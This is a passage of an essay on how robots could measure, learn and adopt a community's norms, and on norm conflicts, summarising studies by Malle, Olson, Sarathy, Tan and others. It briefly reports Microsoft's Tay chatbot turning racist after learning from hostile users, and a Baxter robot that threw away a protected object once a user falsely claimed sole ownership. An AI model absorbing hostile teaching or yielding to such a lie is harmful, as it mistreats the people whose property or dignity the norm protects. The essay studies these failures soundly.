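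Malle ran four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In Study 1, 120 people each received 23 terms, either for prescriptions or for prohibitions, and dragged them into order from strongest to weakest. A few terms, such as "optional" and "permitted", expressed permission and served as anchors. He dropped 26 people whose answers were missing or too incomplete.

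He measured agreement by the average correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's. He also used the intraclass correlation, a much stricter test that estimates how far one randomly chosen person's answers generalise to another's. The two figures were 0.76 and 0.59 for prohibitions, and 0.60 and 0.37 for prescriptions. Nine people tended to rank the terms in the opposite order from everyone else, perhaps because they misread the instructions. Without them, the figures rose to 0.88 and 0.79 for prohibitions, and to 0.69 and 0.48 for prescriptions.

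For comparison, Malle looked at other studies in which people judged how good or bad various actions were. Agreement was 0.68 and 0.46 for good actions and 0.72 and 0.51 for bad ones. He concludes that people agree about prescription words nearly as well as they agree about good actions, but this is true only after he excludes the dissenters. People agreed about prohibition words better than about bad actions, with or without the exclusions.

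In Study 2, people rated terms instead of ranking them. Each of the 393 people in the analysis scored about a dozen terms from 1 to 10, and the average scores correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks from Study 1. Malle put some words on two different lists, and their scores differed by an average of only 0.09 between lists, so the surrounding words made little difference.

In Study 3, 202 people imagined joining a new community and learning its norms. They judged how strongly the community wanted its members to do or avoid something based on the word it used, such as "essential" or "barred". The same people rated words of permission on a scale from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Discretionary" was close to neutral (−0.05), but "permitted" leaned towards encouragement (0.41) and "tolerated" towards discouragement (−0.25).

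For Study 4, Malle picked eight promising terms of each type. The 190 people in the analysis ranked the terms and then rated them from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). He kept the terms whose 95% confidence intervals around the average did not overlap in either task, which left five levels for each type.

| Level | Prescription | Mean rating | Prohibition | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
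| 5 (strongest) | required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| 4 | expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| 3 | called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| 2 | encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| 1 | suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

The order of these words is well supported, since it held up across different samples, tasks and lists. The number of levels is less certain. A confidence interval, which shows how precisely a study has estimated an average, narrows as the sample grows, so more of the words would probably have separated with several thousand participants. Malle also chose terms for Study 4 partly to fill the weak end and reach five levels. Earlier studies found four or five levels with various combinations of words, which he takes as a sign that the levels are psychologically real. But those studies had roughly 50 to 100 people per list, and similar precision alone could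 produce similar numbers of levels.

The gaps between the words' scores also matter if a robot is to calculate with those scores. "Barred" scored 2.2 points above "unacceptable", while "forbidden" scored only 1.1 points above "barred". Malle leaves open whether the size of such gaps is meaningful or only the order of the words. The weak end of the scale is nearly empty. Even "frowned upon" scored 4.25, so the scale has no word for the faintest norms, such as which armrest to use on a plane.

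A larger limitation is that nobody in these studies judged an action. The studies show that English speakers share a graded vocabulary for norms, but not how strong any particular norm is, or whether people store a strength with each norm they know. Malle asks whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one, whatever the actions are. He also expects the scale to strongly predict how bad people think a violation is. Researchers could test this by having one group choose the word that fits each norm and another group judge the violations.

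All the terms were English and all the participants came from one website, so other languages may divide the range differently. A robot could already use the scale to interpret instructions, though. If a ward sister tells it that visitors are "expected" to leave by eight and that running is "forbidden", the robot has some evidence about which rule she would rather it enforce.

### Strength as a number between 0 and 1

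Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, normally has one symbol for each type of norm and doesn't represent degrees. In 2019, Malle and colleagues proposed giving the symbol a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means permitted and 1 means prescribed. They would represent prevalence as a confidence interval around this value.

A single axis has the advantage that it can preserve the equivalence, in ordinary deontic logic, between prescribing an action and prohibiting its omission. If staying with a fallen patient has the value 0.9 on the new scale, leaving the patient can have the value 0.1. The strength of a norm is then its distance from 0.5 in either direction.

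One could also convert Malle's ratings to this scale, though the paper doesn't do so. "Frowned upon" would come to about 0.34, "forbidden" to 0.02 and "suggested" to 0.72. "Called for" and "unacceptable", which both scored 7.31, would be equally far from the middle, so a robot would treat failing to do something "called for" as exactly as bad as doing something "unacceptable". The robot would need that comparison when a prescription conflicts with a prohibition, but no participant made it, because different people rated the prescriptions and the prohibitions.

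The midpoint is also ambiguous. Suppose everyone in an office building agrees that people may stand wherever they like in the lift, so the value for standing on the left is 0.5. If half of them insist on greeting the other passengers and the other half insist on silence, the average value for greeting is also 0.5, although almost nobody considers it optional.

The interval is supposed to help here, but whether it does depends on how one calculates it. A confidence interval for an average narrows as more people answer. If 1,000 people split evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√1,000 ≈ 0.016, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. The robot would conclude with high confidence that greeting people is optional.

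Alternatively, the interval could cover the range of individual opinions. For the greeting, it would then run from 0 to 1, which does reveal the dispute. But a robot that had just arrived and knew nothing about the building would have the same interval. A robot should behave differently in the two cases, because asking a few passengers would give it the information it lacks but would not settle a dispute among them.

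Using the interval for prevalence also confuses how often people follow a norm with how sure they are of what it demands. Hospital staff may all agree that they must clean their hands and still often fail to do it. The low prevalence would give this norm a wide interval despite their agreement.

A robot could avoid these problems by also storing, for each norm, what share of people hold each view, how many people it has evidence from, and, separately, how many comply. It would then record that 100% of people consider standing on the left permitted, while 50% consider the greeting prescribed and 50% consider it prohibited. These records would still omit how firmly people defend a permission. A wheelchair user's permission to ride in the lift matters much more than anyone's permission to hum in it, but both score 0.5.

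### Whether moral norms outrank conventions

If moral norms always ranked above conventions, a designer would need measurements only to rank norms of the same kind. The designer would still need a way to tell moral norms from conventional ones. The psychologist Elliot Turiel gave the best-known account of the difference in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983).

In studies of this kind, a researcher tells a child about a transgression, such as hitting a classmate or talking without raising one's hand. The researcher then asks how serious it was, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school or country, and why. Children typically answer that hitting is serious and wrong everywhere, even if the teacher allows it, because it hurts. They say that talking out of turn is less serious and depends on the school's rules. On Turiel's account,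 then, moral norms are more serious than conventions, hold everywhere, do not depend on authority, and concern harm, justice or rights.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged this account in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They objected that earlier researchers had relied mainly on playground harms, and they asked adults about other kinds. In one story, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Far more people accepted the whipping when the story was set 300 years ago, when the practice was common, than in the present. In another, people were more willing to accept the physical abuse of military trainees if the authorities had not prohibited it. Many participants treated the wrongness of these harms as depending on time and authority, as if the rules against them were conventions.

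The philosopher Shaun Nichols had already reported the opposite mismatch in *Norms with Feeling* (2002). People said it was wrong for a dinner guest to spit into his glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it, although the guest harmed nobody.

Defenders of Turiel can reply that participants were asking themselves whether the whipping was unjust. On this view, someone who sees it as an accepted punishment in 1700 and as an assault today is applying the same principle to different circumstances. This reply is plausible, but it makes the distinction much less useful for a robot. A robot can fairly easily detect that someone would get hurt, but it would have to judge whether the harm was unjust.

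A moral norm need not outrank a convention. Taking a colleague's pen without asking is a moral violation by Turiel's criteria, and wearing a swimsuit to a funeral is a conventional one, but most communities would surely object more to the swimsuit. Moral violations are more serious on average, but that isn't enough to justify a fixed rule that ranks moral norms above conventions.

Malle views norms as coming in degrees and suggests that moral and conventional norms may be two prototypes on a continuum, though none of his four studies tested this suggestion. *Norms* (2025), a handbook chapter on norms in moral psychology, similarly maintains that social and moral norms are difficult to separate without adopting a particular theory.

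A continuum of strength easily accounts for the pen and the swimsuit, but it omits whether a norm depends on authority, which Turiel's questions test. A robot needs this information to know who can waive a norm. A head librarian can let everyone talk for an afternoon, and a hospital manager can open a ward outside visiting hours, but neither can make it acceptable to hit someone. Equally strong norms may differ in this respect, so a robot should record both a norm's strength and who, if anyone, may suspend it. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people's answers about authority will sometimes be surprising.

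### Lists of the most important norms

Some scholars have looked for a short list of norms that matter everywhere, rather than measuring norms one at a time. The philosopher Bernard Gert proposed ten moral rules in *Common Morality* (2004) and other books. Five of them forbid causing particular harms: do not kill, do not cause pain, do not disable, do not deprive of freedom, and do not deprive of pleasure. The other five are rules that people usually cause harm by breaking: do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat, obey the law, and do your duty. Gert distinguishes these rules from moral ideals, such as relieving pain, which he encourages people to follow but does not generally require.

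Gert does not rank the ten rules. Like W. D. Ross, who drew up an earlier list of duties, he allows exceptions. Someone may break a rule if an impartial, rational person could accept everyone knowing that they may break it in the same circumstances. Gert thinks impartial, rational people will sometimes disagree, partly because they rank harms differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a year of pain is worse than losing a limb.

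A great strength of the list is that it starts with killing, which counting mentions would miss. It is less useful in the hospital corridor case. A robot's job would include both keeping the corridor clear and staying with fallen patients, so both norms fall under "do your duty". To choose between them, the robot would have to work out which harms were likely to follow, and the list includes no method for comparing those harms.

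Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. They take these problems from game theory's account of situations in which everyone can gain, and derive seven solutions: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting prior possession. The theory predicts that every society will regard all seven as morally good.

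To test the prediction, they searched an archive of ethnographic reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and coded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 resulting observations, the behaviour was considered good. In the exception, one ethnographer reported that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired open theft as a display of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

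The coders found respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping kin in 47, helping the group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32 and fairness in only 9. These figures don't rank the values by importance. Curry and colleagues note that societies with more ethnographic material tended to show more of the seven values (r = 0.43). Some categories were also broader than others. Helping kin could take many forms, while fairness covered only dividing a resource to prevent a dispute. The coders initially agreed poorly about fairness because one of them had counted sharing in general.

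The researchers could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, some putting family before the group and others putting the group first. The records contained 18 other cases of values in conflict, half of them between family and group, but these did not establish which value should take priority. The theory does suggest that cooperation is bad only when it comes at the expense of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Without a way to measure the size of a cooperative gain, though, this principle settles only the easy cases.

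Surprisingly, none of the seven rules forbids killing or hurting people. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that hitting someone without provocation is a basic moral violation everywhere and may be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for property. A robot with only the seven rules could classify an assault as a failure of reciprocity or group loyalty, but it would miss that the assault is wrong mainly because it hurts someone.

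Studies of how seriously people take particular offences provide better evidence of a shared ranking. Curry and colleagues' supplement lists an earlier study with samples from India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general consensus on how far people should tolerate various antisocial acts, how much official punishment each deserved, and how the acts ranked against one another. Agreement among six countries does not prove that the ranking is universal, but the study at least compares norms directly.

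The norms of ordinary good behaviour are at the other end of the range. In the 2025 survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating, flirting and using a mobile phone, in 10 situations, such as a library, a bus, a job interview and a funeral. Each person rated a random subset of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

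Ratings differed much more between situations than between societies. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Kimmo Eriksson gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people all over the world consider inappropriate at a funeral but fine while walking down the street. A table of everyday norms from one country would therefore be a reasonable starting point for building robots for another.

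Eriksson and colleagues also asked whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Judgements of vulgarity depended mostly on the behaviour, while judgements of inconsiderateness depended more on the situation. Societies agreed closely on which complaint fitted which case but gave the complaints different weights. Those that valued care and liberty more than purity, authority and loyalty had more permissive norms overall. They were relatively tolerant of vulgar behaviour and relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. So a robot that moved from Sweden to Ethiopia, the survey's two extremes on this measure, could keep most of its knowledge of what bothers people but might have to adjust its estimates of how much each thing bothers them.

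Everyday norms also seem to change slowly. The overall pattern for 12 of the behaviours was very similar to that in a survey from 2000 to 2003. But crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison, and arguing had become less acceptable in most of them.

The survey relied on convenience samples with an average age of 27, and more than half of the participants were students, so the figures for any one society are rough. A more basic limit is that appropriateness ratings don't separate what is required from what is merely fine. People may rate both talking in a job interview and eating in a park as highly appropriate, though only the talking is required.

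The survey could not have ranked the most serious norms either. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) defines an everyday behaviour as a conscious act that some people do regularly, that most people could do, and that is possible almost anywhere. Research of this kind therefore ranks singing at a funeral against eating in a library, but leaves out theft and murder. Gert covers the most serious norms and Curry covers the cooperative ones, but neither provides a common scale for comparing them with everyday manners.

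### What a community demands and what is right

A complete scale of how strongly a community demands each norm would still only describe what the community insists on, and communities have insisted on terrible things. Curry and colleagues cite surveys of the anthropological record which found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. In another sample, 38 of 168 societies considered it a moral imperative for a kin group to avenge its members. In some of those societies, a robot that treated the most strongly demanded norms as the most important would conclude that avenging a relative mattered more than sparing the killer's life.

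People who campaigned against slavery in societies that accepted it knew what their neighbours demanded and thought their neighbours were wrong. If such campaigners can be right, moral importance is different from what a community demands, and a survey of those demands cannot measure it. Some theorists would deny this difference. On a strong reading of Malle and Robbins's view that morality depends on a community's standards, the norms a community demands most are the ones that matter most there, so a robot that identified them correctly could not be wrong about which norms matter most.

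Robot builders face a practical problem however this dispute is settled, because demand also depends on who is able to make demands. Visitors to a hospital will complain at once about a robot that talks too loudly at night, but a confused patient who has had nothing to drink since the morning may not complain at all. A robot that learned the strength of norms from the warnings and reprimands it heard would learn to be quiet before it learned to check whether patients had water.

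## How a robot could learn a community's norms, and which of them it should adopt

Complaints alone would mislead a robot on that ward, but it could also learn from other evidence. A nurse could tell it to check that patients have water. It could also watch nurses refill the jugs, or notice that patients feel better after a drink. Malle and colleagues (2019) sort the evidence for norms into four kinds: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and people's approval or disapproval.

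### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Instructions are the most direct evidence of a community's norms. They can show how common a practice is ("Everybody here is making a donation"), and words such as "suggested" or "required" show how strong the norm is. But people seldom state norms aloud, and few laws appear on signs. Instructions are also incomplete. A robot told to "be quiet in the patients' rooms" still has to work out whether it may answer a patient's question.

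Behaviour is a much more plentiful source of evidence about norms. Newcomers to a cafeteria look around to see whether people clear their own dishes, and children infer norms from what others do from the age of two or three. But when people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. If a thousand visitors walk past a medicine cupboard without opening it, a robot can't tell whether opening it is forbidden or nobody wanted to.

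People's behaviour reflects what they want as well as the norms they follow. Malle and colleagues suggest uniformity as a clue to a norm, since people queue for ice cream in much the same way but eat it in many different ways. The clue is weak, though, because walking upright is among the most uniform behaviours and, as they point out, it results from anatomy.

The consequences of an action help show whether a person is following a norm or a desire. Everyone at the ice-cream stand would rather be served at once, so waiting is a burden, and a norm would explain why they accept it. Benefits to other people, as with tipping or holding a door, can also suggest a norm. To use this evidence, a robot must infer what people want and compare what they did with what they could have done. In 2019, Malle and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could do this. Even a robot with this ability would make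 mistakes, because people also accept burdens that no norm demands, as marathon runners do.

Disapproval is clear evidence of a prohibition, and its intensity indicates the norm's strength. But to observe disapproval, the robot has to wait until someone breaks the norm or break it itself. Approval is less helpful because people rarely praise others for meeting a prescription, such as standing in line. They mostly praise conduct that exceeds the norm, so a robot that learned from praise might conclude that everyone must give up their place in line to strangers.

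A prohibition that everyone obeys, like the one on the medicine cupboard, produces almost no evidence of the last three kinds. The robot depends on someone telling it about such norms. Malle and colleagues conclude that a machine will not become norm-competent through observation alone.

### An interval for each norm

A robot needs a way to combine whatever evidence it collects. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) proposed storing an interval between 0 and 1 for each norm. The lower number, "belief", is the weight of evidence that supports the norm, and the upper number, "plausibility", is the weight that does not contradict it. If the interval for "talking is permitted in the library" is [0.3, 0.6], then 0.3 of the weight supports the permission, 0.4 counts against it and 0.3 is uncommitted.

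These intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that does not require starting probabilities. A robot that knows nothing about a norm assigns it the interval [0, 1], whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either ignorance or evenly balanced evidence.

With each new piece of evidence, the robot updates the belief as follows:

new belief = *p*₁ × old belief + *p*₂ × belief given the new evidence

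The weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1, and the robot updates the plausibility in the same way. Both values given the new evidence are 1 if a source clearly endorses the norm and 0 if the source clearly rejects it.

Olson imagines a people called the Flarps. One of them, Karli, says that people don't have to wear shoes in public, while another, Demarcus, yells "put on shoes!" Suppose a robot uses *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.2 to judge whether the Flarps require shoes.

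| Evidence | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Karli says no | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 |
| Demarcus says yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 |

If Demarcus had spoken first, the interval would have been [0.16, 0.80], because the latest evidence counts most. This weighting is useful when norms are changing but arbitrary when they are not. If both had said no, the interval would have been [0, 0.64]. The interval is 0.64 wide in all three cases, so its width depends on the amount of evidence, not on whether people agree.

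This feature lets a robot distinguish its own ignorance from disagreement among people. A robot new to the lift where passengers disagree about greetings would assign the interval [0, 1] to "greeting is required". After questioning a hundred passengers, it would assign a narrow interval near 0.5.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on people's yes-or-no answers about what was permitted in a library and a boardroom. Two simulated agents moved from the library into the boardroom. Agent 1 could always identify which room it was in. Agent 2 could not do this reliably near the doorway, and it counted the evidence from there towards both rooms.

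| Permission | People who said "yes" | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | 0.63–1.00 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27–0.64 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57–0.94 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21–0.57 | 0.33–0.55 |

Agent 1's intervals all include the share of people who said yes. They are about equally wide whether or not people agreed with each other, although Sarathy and colleagues write that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement. Agent 2's intervals are narrower because it used more data, but none of the five includes the share of people who said yes. Some of Agent 2's evidence came from the wrong room, and its narrow intervals did not reflect that.

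In a companion test on a library and a jogging path, Sarathy and colleagues used the judgements of 30 people, and the intervals again narrowed towards the human averages. Both tests used explicit answers, which are much less noisy than behaviour. In a real library, the method would count a quiet reader as endorsing quiet, but also a child running past the shelves as endorsing running. The designer can give the child's conduct less weight, but choosing that weight already requires some idea of who knows the norms.

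### How far to trust an informant

Sarathy and colleagues gave every participant equal weight. Olson argues that a robot should weight speakers by how likely they are to be saying what they believe. Karli was speaking freely in a library, so the robot might rate her reliability at 0.9. Demarcus seemed to be under pressure from his boss, so it might rate his at 0.3. The remaining weight, 0.1 for Karli and 0.7 for Demarcus, is uncommitted, which means it counts neither for nor against a norm.

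Olson combines the two statements with Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights:

- Both are reliable: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- Only Karli is reliable: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
- Only Demarcus is reliable: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.
- Neither is reliable: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

Their statements contradict each other, so the two cannot both be reliable about the Flarps. The rule therefore discards the 0.27 and divides the other figures by the remaining 0.73. The belief that shoes are *not* required comes to 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.86, and its plausibility is 0.96. The midpoint between these is 0.91, just above the cut-off of 0.9 at which Olson's robot accepts that the Flarps hold a norm. Olson chose the cut-off arbitrarily.

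Discarding the contradiction can produce a narrow interval from very little evidence. If both speakers had a reliability of 0.9, the interval for "shoes are required" would be about 0.47 to 0.53 after only two statements. The weighted update above would need 14 informants to produce an interval that narrow. A robot that took a narrow interval as a sign of ample evidence would stop asking too soon.

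The reliability figures are harder to estimate. Olson proposes that a listener consider how often it would speak honestly in the speaker's position, but concedes that a new robot has no such experience to draw on. One speaker could also flood the robot with repeated statements, so Olson suggests that the robot may need to count only each person's latest statement.

### Teaching a robot before it starts work

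In 2020, Malle and colleagues proposed teaching a robot its norms before it meets the public. Researchers would first compile a "starting norm base" for the robot's role. For a robot nurse's assistant, they would consult training materials and hospital manuals, interview the people affected, and ask community members to list norms. They would then load these norms into a program without a body.

The program next plays a "norm-learning game" with human teachers. A teacher might say that the program is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants medication delivered to Ms Jones. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them. If the program has mistaken the context, the teacher names the right one. If it lacks a norm, such as asking the chief physician before collecting pain medication, the teacher adds it. If it proposes walking through an open door before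 announcing itself, the teacher tells it which action matters more.

Later versions of the game use virtual reality, and a physical robot starts work only after people have found the program reliable. The method partly solves the problem of invisible prohibitions, because the program can propose something forbidden without hurting anyone. But a teacher can correct only what the program proposes. If no task in the game leads the program to open the medicine cupboard, it may never learn that opening the cupboard is forbidden.

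The program can also compare its teachers' answers and point out contradictions. Whether any of this works is unknown. The chapter's results come from experiments on how people list and recognise norms, and Malle and colleagues say the robot model has not yet been fully tested.

### A robot that learned about ownership

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a narrower system that has been through such tests. Their robot, described in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, learns which objects it may handle. They note that someone who tells it "Don't, that's Casey's!" about a mug conveys that the mug belongs to Casey, that the robot must not pick it up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

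The system stores prohibitions as explicit rules, such as "do not throw away anything that someone owns", and permissions for particular objects. It separately stores the probability that each person owns each object. If it calculates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it applies the rule with a strength of 0.75. It does not throw the wallet away if that strength exceeds a threshold the user sets.

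To learn a rule from examples, the program starts with a blanket prohibition and adds conditions, such as the object's owner or colour, until the rule covers the forbidden cases and few of the allowed ones. People can also state a rule directly. The program estimates who owns an unclaimed object from its position, its colour and who last used it. It can also infer ownership from a prohibition. If the only rule against throwing things away concerns owned objects, and someone stops the robot from binning a cup, somebody probably owns the cup.

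Tan and colleagues simulated 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and the other five had no owner. The program had to learn three rules from examples: don't throw away anything owned, don't pick up anything belonging to person 2, and don't collect anything red. The table gives the accuracy of its learned rules, averaged over 100 trials. A program that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%.

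| Share of permissions the program was given | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

With fewer examples, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even when they gave the right answers. In another test, the program had to clear the table while people corrected its mistakes. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes whether it was told to throw everything away or to collect everything. A program that never learned made 15 mistakes under the first instruction but only 8.75 under the second, so learning helped much less there.

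The researchers also filmed the system running on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When a user cried "No Baxter, that's mine!", it stopped and then avoided the other red objects, correctly predicting that the user owned them too. When a second user asked it to throw one of them away, it apologised and refused. It complied once he claimed to be the sole owner, so anyone willing to lie could get around the ownership norm it had learned.

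The system learns only rules about the robot's own actions, and it doesn't cover borrowing or decide between conflicting norms. But it stores the rules separately from the evidence about who owns what, so a user who finds a mistake can correct the rule or the ownership record without retraining the robot.

### Copying conduct without representing norms

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what people do and infers what they seem to be trying to achieve, usually as a set of scores for outcomes or actions. It then acts to earn high scores itself. Malle and colleagues accept that this can capture patterns of behaviour in particular contexts, and perhaps how strong some norms are.

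But unless a designer adds more structure, the program cannot distinguish actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community. It also struggles with norms that apply only to some people. After watching a classroom where students sit quietly while the teacher stands and talks, it might infer that the teacher is breaking the rules.

Even when such a robot behaves correctly, it does not represent norms, so it cannot notice when two of them conflict. Suppose it has watched nurses keep a corridor clear and stop there only when a patient falls. It would probably stop for a fallen patient too, because stopping had the higher score. But if a porter came up behind it with another patient in danger, a situation the nurses had never faced, its scores might be a poor guide, and it would have no sign that it should ask for help.

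This objection applies to plain inverse reinforcement learning, but not to all learning from behaviour. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) proposes that people explain one another's conduct partly by individual desires and partly by norms that everyone in a context shares. If visitors on different errands all avoid walking on a lawn, a shared rule explains this better than tastes that happen to coincide. A program that reasons this way learns something it can state as a norm. Malle and colleagues also cite algorithms by Kasenberg and Scheutz that learn explicit norms from behaviour and can recognise conflicts between them.

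### What language models can predict

Large language models learn from text in which people describe, praise and complain about one another's conduct. Such text may partly make up for the lack of visible evidence about prohibitions, because people write about many violations that a robot would never witness.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling et al., 2025) compared how well several AI models and individual people could predict the average rating of how appropriate various everyday acts were. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the human participants, and other leading models did better than nearly all of them.

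This is strong evidence that the models can predict the consensus on everyday manners. But the people appear to have given their own opinions instead of guessing the average, which gives the models an advantage in the comparison. An average also hides disputes like the one over greetings in the lift. The models made systematic errors and tended to make the same ones, so a second model would be a weak check on the first.

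Predicting a norm is also much easier than acting on it. In the NormAct simulations, leading models usually failed to follow a norm that nobody had mentioned. A robot builder therefore has to make sure the model applies its knowledge of norms to each plan.

One way to teach a robot norms is to give it written rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind used AI models to generate such rules from real-world data and then amend them, adding nuance where a rule was too blunt. On the researchers' own benchmark, the best generated rules agreed with human judgements of what a robot should do more often than rules written by people did. An advantage of written rules is that people can read them and object. However, automatic revision can only bring the rules closer to the judgements the researchers collected, so it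 will not correct a mistake shared by the people who made those judgements.

### Unjust and disputed norms

Every method so far takes a community's conduct or opinions as its standard. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and became so racist and misogynistic that the company withdrew it within a day. Malle and colleagues treat this as a problem of bad teachers, which human children also face, and trust the community to make up for the failings of some teachers. That is reasonable when the bad teachers are a minority. In a society that demanded blood revenge, the majority would teach the robot the wrong norm, and better learning would only make it follow that norm more reliably.

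Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which designers give the robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms and it learns the rest. A fixed norm could make the ward robot check that patients had water even if nobody complained. Because the robot also updates its starting norms, designers would have to protect some of them from revision, but the proposal does not settle which. Protecting a norm keeps it from drifting but also prevents the robot from correcting it if the designers were mistaken. Laws are an imperfect guide to which norms to protect, since some have been unjust.

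Experts could review what the robot has learned. A senior nurse, for example, would notice if a robot had picked up the staff's habit of skipping handwashing. Malle and colleagues build some expertise into the starting norm base through manuals and interviews, though they leave later corrections to ordinary community members. But reviewers cannot check every small adjustment a robot makes in daily use, and professions have blind spots. Nurses, patients and relatives may also disagree about how long visitors should stay, and clinical training does not make the nurses' answer right.

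A robot could also learn from several groups and keep their norms separate. Malle and colleagues' 2020 formal definition attaches each norm to a community, and Olson suggests comparing the beliefs of subgroups. Keeping the norms separate would reveal disagreements that an average hides and prevent a large group's norms from overriding a small group's. But the robot still wouldn't know whose norm to follow when a patient and a visitor want different things. This approach also protects only the groups that someone thinks to ask, and the confused patient may not be able to answer.

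Olson objects to any robot that adopts norms solely because people hold them, and explains why with a story from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him, and as a joke they tell him that the moon is made of cheese. Even if this turned out to be true, Joe would not have known it, because he would have believed his friends even if it were false. Similarly, a robot that learned from decent people that murder is wrong would be right by luck, since it would have accepted the opposite from murderers.

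Olson therefore separates learning what a community believes from adopting those beliefs. The robot can record that the Flarps approve of something, and use this to predict their behaviour, without approving of it too. Before adopting a norm, the robot must be able to justify it by moral principles that do not depend on what the Flarps say.

Of the four replies, only this one gives the robot itself grounds for rejecting a norm that everyone around it accepts. But someone has to choose the principles, and a robot with a mistaken principle would reject good norms as confidently as bad ones. Olson assumes that there are objective moral truths, and doubts that machine ethics has much to offer if there are none. A designer could build in a principle against harm without settling whether such truths exist, though people who reject the principle would have no reason to accept the robot's verdicts.

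Moral principles also don't determine most everyday norms. A principle against letting people suffer justifies checking the water jugs, but the robot can't use it to decide whether to greet people in the lift.

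## What it means for two norms to conflict

A robot could learn every norm on a ward correctly, adopt only the just ones, and still be unable to follow them all. Malle and colleagues describe a norm conflict as a situation in which every action violates at least one norm. Doing nothing counts as an action here, so a robot that freezes when a patient falls still violates a norm.

Whether norms conflict depends on what the robot can do as well as on what the norms demand. If it can stay with the fallen patient and also pull in against the wall, it can follow both norms. So a robot has to look for a plan that satisfies both before it concludes that it must break one. The models in NormAct sometimes missed such plans.

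A robot also has to consider all its norms together. Suppose it has three deliveries due by noon and enough battery for two. It can make any two of them, so a program that compared the duties only in pairs would miss the conflict among all three.

Permissions cannot cause a conflict in this sense, because nobody violates a permission by not using it. If one nurse says the robot may enter a room and another says it must not, the robot can satisfy both by staying out. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which the nurses' statements do conflict because the same act cannot be both permitted and forbidden. The broader definition suits a robot while it is still working out what people want, and the narrower one when it has to act.

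### Kinds of conflict

Two norms conflict most plainly when one requires an act that the other forbids. In an example from Olson and colleagues, your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, and now she tells you to help her cook some vegetables. Her earlier prohibition covers every way of helping her cook, including this one.

A prohibition on a general kind of act covers all its specific forms, while a requirement to perform that kind of act lets you choose the form. If someone tells you to help her but not to help her cook, for example, you can follow both instructions by laying the table. Olson and colleagues use this asymmetry to show that some supposed conflicts between norms are not conflicts.

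Other conflicts arise when an agent is required to do two things but cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes someone who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch, but whose child then starts choking and needs to go to hospital. A designer could not have found this conflict by reading the rules, because nothing in their wording reveals it. A single norm can also require two incompatible acts. Greenspan (1983) discusses a doctor who ought to save each of two patients, equally in need, but cannot save both. Ranking the doctor's norms would not help, because the same norm requires both acts.

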